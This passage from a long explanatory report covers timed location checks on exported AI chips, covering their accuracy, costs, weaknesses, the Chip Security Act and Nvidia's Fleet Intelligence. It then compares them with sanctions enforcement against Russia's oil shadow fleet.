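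The same reply doesn't show that the chip is in Johor, because Kuala Lumpur, the Indonesian island of Batam and Singapore itself are all within 450 km. IAPS considers ruling out a forbidden country much easier than finding a chip. To tell whether a chip had moved from Malaysia to Indonesia, an enforcer would need more landmarks or a visit.

Now suppose the owner reports that a chip is in Taiwan, and it answers a Taipei landmark in 3 milliseconds. The circle again has a radius of 450 km, but Fuzhou is only 255 km from Taipei, so the chip could be in Taiwan or Fuzhou. Only a reply in under 1.7 milliseconds would rule out Fuzhou. A chip in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, couldn't reply that fast. Kaohsiung is almost 300 km from Taipei, so the round trip over fibre takes about 3 milliseconds even on a perfectly straight cable.

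Kaohsiung would therefore need its own landmark. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and a landmark on that stretch of Taiwan's coast would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the chip being on the opposite shore. Even half a millisecond spent signing the reply would use more than half of that time. The design note recommends placing landmarks especially close together near the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas.

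Whether a location check can rule out China depends partly on the signal speed it assumes. IAPS used measured network times between data centres to compare a chip in Tokyo with one in Shanghai, assuming that the nearest landmark was in Osaka. The Tokyo round trip took 9.33 milliseconds, so at fibre speed the chip could be at most 933 km from Osaka, just short of China. The Shanghai round trip took 48.48 milliseconds, which raised the maximum distance to 4,848 km, so the chip could have been in China and would have needed investigating.

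At vacuum speed, however, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to 1,400 km, which is too large to rule out Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. An honest owner in Tokyo would therefore fail the stricter test. IAPS found in experiments with real network times that this might happen in more than half of cases. The obvious remedy is a landmark in Tokyo, since the chip could reply to it much faster.

### How this differs from AIS

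A timed check infers a chip's location from how quickly it replies, whereas AIS relies on the position a ship reports. Someone who controls the chip or its network can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided the chip itself answered.

A slow reply does not show where the chip is. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, and light in a vacuum could cover that distance and back in about 133 milliseconds. If a reply takes longer than that, the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

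The check also shifts the burden of proof to the chip's owner. When a ship broadcasts a false AIS position, investigators have to disprove it. With timed signals, BIS could require owners to provide regular, fast replies from their chips as a condition of receiving them. CNAS describes the feature as a way for owners to prove that their chips are outside China.

Honest owners may want to add delay for privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more secure AI hardware, suggests that a device could delay its replies as much as possible while still confirming that it is in the permitted region. A cloud company could then show that its chips are outside China without revealing which building they are in.

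Combining readings from several landmarks can also give an estimate of where a chip is, not just a limit on how far away it can be. One approach in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses past measurements to calculate how well each possible place fits each landmark's reading, then picks the place that fits all of them best. The design note cites tests that were accurate to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

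An estimate of a chip's position is more informative than a maximum distance but easier to distort. IAPS cites attacks that added delay to shift an estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. It recommends a fixed time limit as a defence. A chip that responds after the limit hasn't shown that it is outside the restricted country, so an evader gains nothing by adding delay.

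### What officials would have to trust

Physics sets the timing limit, but the evidence that the right chip replied depends on its secret key. If someone copied the key, a decoy near the landmark could answer while the real chip ran elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia's current protections aren't designed to resist advanced attackers with physical access to the chip. James Petrie, a hardware-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip and very difficult to remove. Each chip has its own key, so an attacker hiding thousands of chips would presumably have to repeat the work for each one.

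Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences. In their test, parts of the chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The landmark sends a new starting number each time, which changes the pattern, so an old answer can't be reused. The maker would have to record each chip's patterns before selling it.

A test of this method used 24 H200 chips, with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. But the test doesn't show that the method could tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips, or that a chip's pattern stays the same as it ages and its temperature changes.

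The calculation is also slow. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark has to time the run as well as the signal's journey. If the run time varied by one part in a thousand, the uncertainty would be 2.9 milliseconds, or 435 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that inconsistent run times could hide a move, so for now the method is better suited to confirming a chip's identity than to measuring its distance.

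Officials also have to trust the landmark's location and its clock. Someone who took over a landmark could make it report a fast reply that never happened. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would be the most exposed, but enforcement doesn't need them, because officials only have to know whether a chip is outside the country. Requiring two landmarks run by different companies to agree would give some protection if one failed.

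The connection between the chip and the landmark also needs protection. Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus says the problem is "solvable with authenticated network connectivity" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, meaning that each side can confirm the other's identity.

Finally, officials need a reliable register of chips, their owners and their reported locations. Without it, they wouldn't know which chips should be responding to location checks or notice when a chip stopped responding. CNAS proposed that owners report to BIS when more than 100 controlled items change location or ownership within three months, if a foreign place or company is involved. That would cover large deals but could miss small ones. The shipments C4ADS found were each worth about as much as one server, so a trader could stay below the threshold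 for a long time.

Even with a complete register, the method can't detect diversion during shipping as it happens because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, it works only once a data centre has installed and connected the chip. A deadline for the first reply would help. CNAS suggests requiring a reply within a month of the shipping date, after which BIS would at least know which chips had not replied.

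### The number of landmarks and their cost

IAPS estimates that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That comes to roughly $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald give the same range, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' software. Both accounts rely on IAPS's work, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

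IAPS gave a much lower figure in its 2024 report. It expected several dozen landmarks to be enough, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty of them would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years. IAPS called these calculations extremely tentative.

The number of landmarks needed depends mainly on geography. IAPS thought several landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from restricted countries. In East Asia and Eastern Europe, a landmark might cover only one large city or its surrounding area.

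Checking many chips shouldn't require many more landmarks. Cho and colleagues warn that active geolocation can be very slow when there are many computers to find and the landmarks are far away. A register avoids much of that problem because it shows which nearby landmark to use. If each check took 20 exchanges of 15 milliseconds, or 0.3 seconds in total, one landmark could check 100,000 chips one after another in a little over eight hours.

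The high estimate of $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the chips. It would buy 500 H100s at $25,000 each, and spread over a million chips it comes to $12.50 per chip per year. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to set up the landmarks. If BIS paid instead, $12.5 million would be nearly a quarter of the roughly $55 million that CNAS reported as the bureau's enforcement budget in 2025. These figures exclude the cost of the register, the work owners would do to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls, and the investigators needed to follow up when chips stop responding.

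## Whether chip location verification would work in practice

The physics behind the timed check is settled, but experience with real AI chips is limited to a few demonstrations and some Nvidia software that the company only recently decided to require certain customers to use. Congress is close to ordering some form of check on advanced chips sold abroad, so regulators may have to deal with the practical objections within about a year.

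### Demonstrations on H100s

Engineers have already tried the check on Nvidia H100s, according to Transformer, using landmark servers from Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. If rented servers are good enough, BIS or a chipmaker could set up landmarks without building its own sites, though it would have to trust Google about where each server was.

*The Chip Security Act*, a reply to industry objections by the Center for AI Safety, also cites working prototypes on H100s. The Center is an American nonprofit that supports the bill. The trial shows that an H100 can sign a challenge and return it over the internet, but neither account reports how large the distance error is or how often a chip in its declared location would fail the check.

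The accuracy figures in the public debate are for the method in general. The Center for AI Safety puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, put it at about 20 miles at best. Light travels 20 miles (32 km) and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so that precision requires a nearby landmark and a chip whose signing time is very short or very predictable.

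Either figure would be accurate enough for the main task. A check accurate to 20 miles couldn't reliably tell a data centre in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, just across the strait, but it could tell either from one in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is much easier than verifying the location of exported chips, because Alphabet owns the chips, the buildings and the network, and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

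### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not discuss whether that could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

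Nvidia changed its position on 30 November 2026, announcing that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that Nvidia is also creating a team for national security and global intelligence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, a new compliance chief will report to the board and to Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November but has since returned.

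The software combines servers' self-reported data with their communication delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is fewer than the roughly 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly must join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

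Partner status gives a cloud company a reason to cooperate. The rule would presumably have applied to Megaspeed, which Nvidia certified as a cloud provider in 2023. It is less likely to cover a buyer like Janford, the Florida property firm, which never claimed to be a cloud company.

Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, whose orders it profits from. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that one of its managers recorded a misleading site visit as a completed inspection. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that BIS certify an independent third party to run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results.

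### What the industry says about feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

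Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing". The magazine published the interview on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia did not respond to its request for confirmation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026). The account therefore comes only from Foster, who supports the bill.

The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification software is "technically feasible to develop". Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said in 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is further evidence that the basic technology exists.

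The association's doubts could still be reasonable if they concern scale. Writing software that locates a chip under good conditions is much easier than making that software work for every exported chip, across thousands of networks, by a legal deadline. In July 2025 the association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any law passed. They also warned that the requirements might cost too much and fail to stop smuggling.

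The trade groups also want proof that the method works at a global scale before anyone has to use it. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, because only wide use can supply that proof. To get around this, CSET suggests that BIS first let each company choose its own method, then compare the results and either require the best one or keep the choice open. Fleet Intelligence could provide some of the missing evidence if Nvidia published how often chips at known, inspected sites failed the check.

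### Fear of back doors

Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, after the Chip Security Act came before Congress. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors (hidden ways into a system that its owner doesn't control) or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely). According to Transformer, Nvidia is reluctant to adopt location verification because it worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its products.

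A timed location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a landmark server, and reveals nothing about the model the chip is training or the data it is processing. Owners could inspect the software, and a chip would keep working wherever it was. The Center for AI Safety points out that the bill, as introduced, could not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and that companies would report a chip to the government only when they had evidence of diversion or tampering.

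Critics have compared the proposal to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for police to read messages. The comparison is weak on technical grounds because a timed reply contains only a signature, not the content of anyone's messages.

Foreign buyers also have to consider what Washington might require next. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until the licence had been checked. That would give someone other than the owner some control over whether the chip runs. The heise online article *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* notes that news of secret trackers in server shipments has also made Chinese suspicions seem more plausible. However, agents put those trackers in selected shipments, and the tracking did not involve the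 chips' own software.

Distrust could push customers towards Chinese suppliers. For now few could switch, because Huawei supplies so much less AI computing power than Nvidia. Beijing also objects to more than possible back doors. When senators moved to add three chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the bills concerns chipmaking machines, not tracking.

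Owners are assured control of the verification software, but an owner who can inspect and update it can probably also turn it off. Regulators can accept this only if a chip that stops responding counts against its owner.

### Offline data centres

Some data centres have no connection to the internet, usually for security, so a landmark can't reach the chips inside them. The trade groups say that there are many such sites and that their owners could not comply with the bill. The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill offers other options, including on-site audits and a certificate from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips.

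A certificate from a large American cloud company is some evidence of where its chips are, because the company has a lot to lose by lying. But it is still a self-report, and the charges against employees of Supermicro and Nvidia show that being based in America doesn't guarantee that a company's staff will follow the rules abroad. On-site audits are stronger evidence if inspectors choose which servers to check and then test them, since prosecutors allege that dummy servers passed an audit that mainly counted boxes.

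The exemption would need limits. A military laboratory can plausibly work offline, but a company that rents computing power to outside customers needs a connection to serve them. If buyers had to declare an offline site before delivery, the seller could check that claim against the buyer's business, and BIS could plan its visits.

### Chips that stop answering

The new owner of a diverted chip has little reason to connect it to an American landmark server, so the usual sign of diversion would probably be no reply rather than a suspiciously slow one. But chips also stop replying for many innocent reasons, such as when operators turn servers off for maintenance, networks fail, or firms put old machines into storage.

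Ordinary breakdowns alone would regularly cause chips to stop responding. If 0.45 percent need replacing each year, as at the American supercomputing centre described earlier, a fleet of a million would lose about 4,500 a year, or 12 a day. Owners would have to report each failure and account for the broken chip, because otherwise they could explain any missing chip by claiming it had broken.

Officials can learn more from a pattern of missed replies than from a single one. If a whole building stops replying for six hours, it has probably lost its connection. If 400 of its 1,000 chips stop replying and stay silent while the rest continue, officials should ask to see those 400. Avellar and Grunewald propose using timed checks for initial detection, followed by a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

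Location verification also requires someone to keep track of which chips should be responding, even after several sales. CSET recommends making one body responsible for recording every chip's intended location, whether that is BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each owner kept its own list, a chip could be removed from the seller's list without ever being added to the buyer's.

### Chips already sold

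A software update can add location verification to chips already in use, if their owners install it. The Center for AI Safety says no hardware changes are necessary, and Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the work could take as little as six months. Sceptics say this schedule is unrealistic because a major chip redesign takes two or three years, but that objection applies mainly to new hardware.

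The update won't recover chips that have already reached China, because their owners have no reason to install it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents. They will matter less as newer chips replace them, but the method would mostly protect future sales.

Lawful foreign owners are a more promising group. Nvidia could make the update a condition of new orders, technical support or partner status. A cloud company that wanted more chips would then have to show where its existing ones are, but a firm that never intended to order again would feel little pressure to comply.

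### Copied keys

The check also depends on each chip's key staying secret, and someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract it. Tee and Happel propose using hardware fingerprints instead, but they have tested the method only on a small scale, so regulators could not require it today.

In the meantime, inspectors can look for copied keys by visiting some sites where every chip answers properly and comparing the serial numbers in the racks with the replies. If replies have been arriving on time for a chip that isn't there, something else has been sending them. Inspectors would miss these substitutions if they visited only sites with failed checks.

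CSET judged methods of locating chips on their accuracy, their security against interference, and whether regulators could verify and repeat the results. Only timed checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, methods based on the structure of a network, inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections fell short on security, according to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of the report's authors.

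### How many alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate location check can produce more false alarms than true ones, because most chips are where they should be. Suppose 10,000 chips in a fleet of a million have been diverted, and the check flags 95 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It would flag 9,500 diverted chips and 19,800 that are where they should be.

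If 1 percent of a fleet of one million chips had been diverted, a check that caught 95 percent of diverted chips and wrongly flagged 2 percent of legitimate ones would flag 9,500 diverted chips and 19,800 legitimate ones. About a third of the 29,300 flags would be correct. The flagged chips would fill about 3,660 eight-chip servers, whereas BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year. If only 0.1 percent of the fleet had been diverted, the check would flag 950 diverted chips and 19,980 legitimate ones, and about one flag in 22 would be correct.

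Repeating the check takes almost no effort and could remove most of the false alarms. If errors are independent, an honest chip has a 2 percent chance of failing once and a 0.04 percent chance of failing twice in a row. The last row of the table instead covers the case where half of the original false alarms come from a lasting problem, such as a landmark that is too far away.

| Rule for flagging a chip | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
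|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Two failed checks, independent errors | 9,025 | 396 | 96% |
| Two failed checks, half of false alarms lasting | 9,025 | About 10,000 | 47% |

The second row is probably too optimistic. A badly placed landmark will make the same chips fail every week even if they were never diverted, as the example of Tokyo and Osaka showed, and a broken server stays broken until someone repairs it. Repeating the check more times won't fix either problem, but an extra landmark would fix the first and a repair record would explain the second. The table may also understate how many diverted chips fail twice, since a chip that has stopped responding usually won't start again.

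Grouping the flags by data centre helps even when errors persist from one check to the next. Suppose the million chips are spread evenly over 1,000 data centres, and that 20 of them each lost 500 chips, 10,000 in all. After a single check, a site with all its chips would have about 20 flagged, and a site missing half its chips would have about 485. Inspectors could start with the 20 sites that had the most flags. If they picked five servers at random at one of these sites, there would be about a 97 percent chance that at least one was missing.

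Small losses are harder to find this way. A site that had lost 10 of its 1,000 chips would have about 29 flags, and roughly 3 in 100 honest sites would have at least that many by chance. A network failure could also put an honest site at the top of the list, so officials should phone the site and run a second check before sending an inspector.

All of these error rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for a large fleet. To account for this uncertainty, CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about cost and detection. Timed checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every combination. The result depends on the ranges CSET chose, but it strongly supports using the cheap timed checks to decide where to send inspectors.

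### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The White House's AI Action Plan endorsed exploring location verification that July. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill in March 2026, but Congress had not passed it by 4 December.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses of the committee's text. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

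The bill allows methods other than timed signals. Its definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and the options include periodic on-site audits, company attestations and signals that reveal a chip's location. The commerce secretary would decide which to require, after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, says chips leaving the United States should carry a tag showing their destination country, but the committee's text would let the secretary choose audits instead.

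A second rule, also due within a year, would cover chips that don't respond. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This puts the burden on the company, because a missing reply is enough to start that period. The time allowed for repairs would also filter out many false alarms, as a second check does in the example above. But if the rule allowed months, a diverted chip could be in use in China long before BIS heard about it.

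The secretary would have two years to assess stronger measures and could then take up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement would be due by December 2027 and the stronger ones might not come until December 2030. The 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first requirement and one year for the assessment. It also required the secretary to adopt suitable measures, whereas under the newer text the secretary "may" do so.

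Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The allegations about the Supermicro warehouses support that concern, though the quoted text would not stop the secretary from requiring surprise visits. Rehman also notes that the bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. This matters because timed checks depend on such a record.

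The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval leaders needed to attach the act and two other bills to the defence bill.

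As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the combined text, so details such as the one-year deadline could still change. Although the leaders had agreed, Congress still had to pass the bill. In 2025 lawmakers removed another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

### When the checks would deter diversion

Location checks could deter some smugglers by making smuggling slower and more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could defeat them. CSET expects the checks to generate leads and impose costs, but a CSET author told Tavenner that exactly how much smuggling they would deter is "unknowable". CSET also thinks the method's weaknesses have received too little attention.

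Timed checks would have made the alleged Supermicro fraud harder, because a dummy server has no AI chip and can't sign a challenge. But the servers on show were in warehouses, where even genuine ones would have been switched off, so a missing reply alone would not have exposed the dummies. A deadline for the first reply would have forced the buyer to explain why thousands of expensive machines had never come online.

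Deadlines work better if the seller still holds part of the order. Suppose a front company orders 2,400 chips at $25,000 each and expects to resell them for one and a half times that price. It would pay $60 million and receive $90 million, gaining $30 million before expenses. If the seller ships 240 chips at a time, and sends the next batch only after the previous one responds from the agreed site, a buyer who diverts the first batch gains $3 million and gets no more chips.

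Shipping in batches would not stop a buyer who installed the whole order and moved it later, as in the Malaysian case that CNAS described. Weekly location checks would at least reveal the move while investigators had recent shipping and payment records to follow. Deterrence would then depend on what action officials can take against the people behind the company.

If only Nvidia's official cloud partners had to verify their chips' locations, smugglers would have more reason to buy through resellers and companies outside the programme. A legal requirement for all covered chips would close that gap for new sales, provided the register recorded every resale.

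### Who is using the chip

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would return the same fast, correctly signed reply in either case.

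The article goes too far in concluding that location data has little value. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore has left, BIS needs to know, no matter who was renting it. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies got more computing power from renting chips than from smuggling them, so location checks address the smaller source.

Identifying the user requires different records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters search corporate filings for hidden owners before a sale, and that cloud companies compare a customer's stated plans with its known business. The ownership search can't be used to monitor a buyer after delivery, and both checks depend on records that a front company may have arranged in advance.

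In Megaspeed's case, regular location checks could have shown whether the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count were still in South-East Asia. Investigators would still have needed Megaspeed's contracts and bank records to learn whether Alibaba was only a customer.

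## Acting on a finding, and how evaders respond

Once officials have identified a tanker carrying sanctioned oil, they can add it to a sanctions list, seize it, or press insurers, ports and flag registries to turn it away. Officials pursuing chip smugglers rely mostly on prosecutions and on sellers' own checks. Evaders adapt to each of these measures, so a measure's results in the first few months are a poor guide to its lasting effect.

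### What designation does to a tanker

An American designation also deters foreign banks, ports and refineries, which risk being sanctioned themselves if they deal with the ship. A European Union designation bars the ship from EU ports and stops European companies from serving it, but a refinery in India or China can still buy its cargo.

By July 2026 the EU had designated 671 ships in Russia's shadow fleet, up from 25 two years earlier, and Britain had designated 621, up from 17, according to *An update on Europe's Russia sanctions* (Brooks and Harris, 2026). The United States had designated 216 by the end of the Biden administration and has added none since.

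*The Impact of Shadow Tanker Designations* (Katinas, Hilgenstock and Pavytska, 2026) measured what happened to tankers' Russian cargoes after the ships were sanctioned. It compared 144 tankers sanctioned by the US but not the EU with 195 sanctioned by the EU but not the US. For each group, it covered the 180 days before designation and two later 180-day periods. These are the results for crude oil.

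| | US: before | US: first period | US: second period | EU: before | EU: first period | EU: second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million barrels a day | 1.71 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| Days per voyage | 20 | 38 | 39 | 25 | 30 | 31 |
| Voyages with a ship-to-ship transfer | 3% | 73% | 50% | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| Destination ports | 51 | 37 | 33 | 45 | 48 | 44 |

The American designations cut the ships' crude volumes by 74 percent at first, but volumes later recovered to 60 percent of their earlier level. Volumes on the EU-listed ships fell more slowly and ended up at half their earlier level. The American effect on refined products lasted, with volumes down 91 percent in the second period.

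Indian refiners largely stopped taking crude from the American-listed ships. India's share of that group's cargoes dropped from 37 percent to 10 percent and then 6 percent, although the study's barrel figures for each country don't match its totals. India's share of cargoes from the EU-listed ships stayed above 50 percent.

Brooks and Harris consider American designations much stronger than the EU's, which seems to conflict with the larger final drop among EU-listed ships. But the EU listings may not account for all of that drop, because Britain has also designated many of the same ships, and Katinas and colleagues ignored British designations when they formed the groups. They also compared the two groups with each other, not with undesignated tankers.

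When a sanctioned ship carries less oil, other ships may make up the difference. Brooks and Harris found that the share of capacity leaving Russia's Baltic ports on shadow tankers and other non-Western ships rose from roughly 25 percent to 70 percent in 2025. They conclude that Europe's designations have had only a limited effect on exports. The Atlantic Council's *The threats posed by the global shadow fleet* calls sanctions on individual vessels "only marginally effective" in shrinking the fleet.

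Many sanctioned ships kept working. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), by CREA, a research group that tracks Russian fuel exports, follows 107 vessels that joined Russia's ship register between January 2025 and June 2026. About 93 of them were already under sanctions when they joined, and 72 of the 107 went on to deliver €7.5 billion of Russian fuel. Since only about 14 of the 107 were unsanctioned, at least about 58 of the 72 must have been under sanctions.

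### What evasion costs the seller

Designation makes each cargo more expensive to move. American designation added 18 days to the average crude voyage. If a tanker costs $50,000 a day, those extra days would cost $900,000, or about $1.30 a barrel on a cargo of 700,000 barrels. The ship also makes roughly half as many voyages a year, so the seller needs more ships.

Buyers' caution can cost the seller far more than the longer voyage does. If buyers demand another $10 a barrel off the price, the seller loses $7 million on the same cargo. Brooks and Harris report that demand for Russian oil fell sharply and the discount on it widened markedly after the United States sanctioned the Russian companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025. Some oil goes unsold for months. According to the Middle East Institute's *How Iran, China and Russia use the shadow fleet*, around 300 million barrels sat unsold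 on shadow tankers in early 2026. At $50 a barrel, that oil would be worth $15 billion.

Washington gave up some of this pressure when the war with Iran pushed up oil prices. It issued waivers for Russian oil already at sea, which offset much of the effect of the Rosneft and Lukoil sanctions. In October 2026 it authorised the sale of sanctioned tankers so they could return to lawful trade, according to FleetLeaks' *US Lifting Sanctions on 'Dark Fleet' Not Expected to Solve Tanker Crisis* (2026). An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence doubted that this would add much tanker capacity, because a large share of the sanctioned ships already seemed to be carrying Russian, Iranian or other restricted oil.

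Effective oil sanctions can raise prices for the country that imposes them. Chip controls don't similarly burden American drivers and voters, though they do cost American chipmakers sales.

### From flag to flag

A tanker needs a flag and insurance to enter most ports, so governments can restrict a ship without going near it. Crews moved from switching off AIS to spoofing it, partly because a missing signal attracts attention. Owners have adapted in a similar way to pressure on flag registries.

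At first, most shadow tankers used open registries, which accept foreign owners, charge low fees and do little vetting. The EU, Britain and the United States pressed the countries behind these registries to remove sanctioned ships. Barbados and Palau removed all of theirs, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds. The EU and Britain also sanctioned Intershipping Services, a private company that ran the Comoros and Gabon registries. Registrations of shadow tankers under the flags of Comoros and Gambia soon collapsed.

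Many owners turned to false flags. CREA counted 101 shadow vessels flying them in October 2025. A false flag leaves a ship stateless and uninsured, which made these tankers easier for European navies and coastguards to stop. By the end of June 2026 the number had dropped to 45.

Evaders then turned to the Russian flag. Of the ships that joined Russia's register after January 2025, 56 percent had flown at least one false flag between their designation and their registration. The American-listed crude tankers also moved from false flags to the Russian flag. In the first 180 days, false flags linked to Comoros accounted for 20 percent of their volume and the Russian flag for 27 percent. In the second period, false flags fell to 3 percent and the Russian flag rose to 85 percent.

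Closing a registry made ships leave it, but many of them moved to Russia's registry, which foreign pressure can't close. Of the sanctioned ships that Comoros had at its peak, 41 now fly the Russian flag, as do 31 of Gambia's.

Russia also takes little care of the ships it accepts. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean while carrying 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas. The ship drifted for more than a month, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with it.

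### Seizures and boardings

A designated ship can keep sailing unless it is seized. After seizing the tanker Skipper in December 2025, the United States imposed what it called a blockade on sanctioned tankers going to and from Venezuela. In January it detained the Marinera in the North Atlantic with British support. The French navy then detained the tanker Grinch in the Mediterranean, and India seized three tankers that the United States had sanctioned for carrying Iranian oil, according to the sanctions-research firm Kharon.

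The Middle East Institute describes the temporary loss of sanctioned Venezuelan oil as having a marginal impact on world supply, because Venezuela sells so little of the world's oil. A navy can also hold only a few of the hundreds of ships involved, so seizures matter mainly if they change how the other ships' owners behave.

Some evidence suggests that they did. In mid-June 2026 the British navy seized the Smyrtos, a tanker carrying Russian oil, in the English Channel. British authorities are trying to prove that its Cameroonian flag was false. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) cites Windward's finding that no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil in the two months to early September.

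Tankers kept moving the oil after switching to the Russian flag. Russia added only three ships to its register in June, down from a peak of 25 in December 2025. It then added 86 ships, all linked to the shadow fleet, between the start of July and early October, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). That is almost 30 a month, compared with about six a month over the previous year and a half. The two sources may count ships differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

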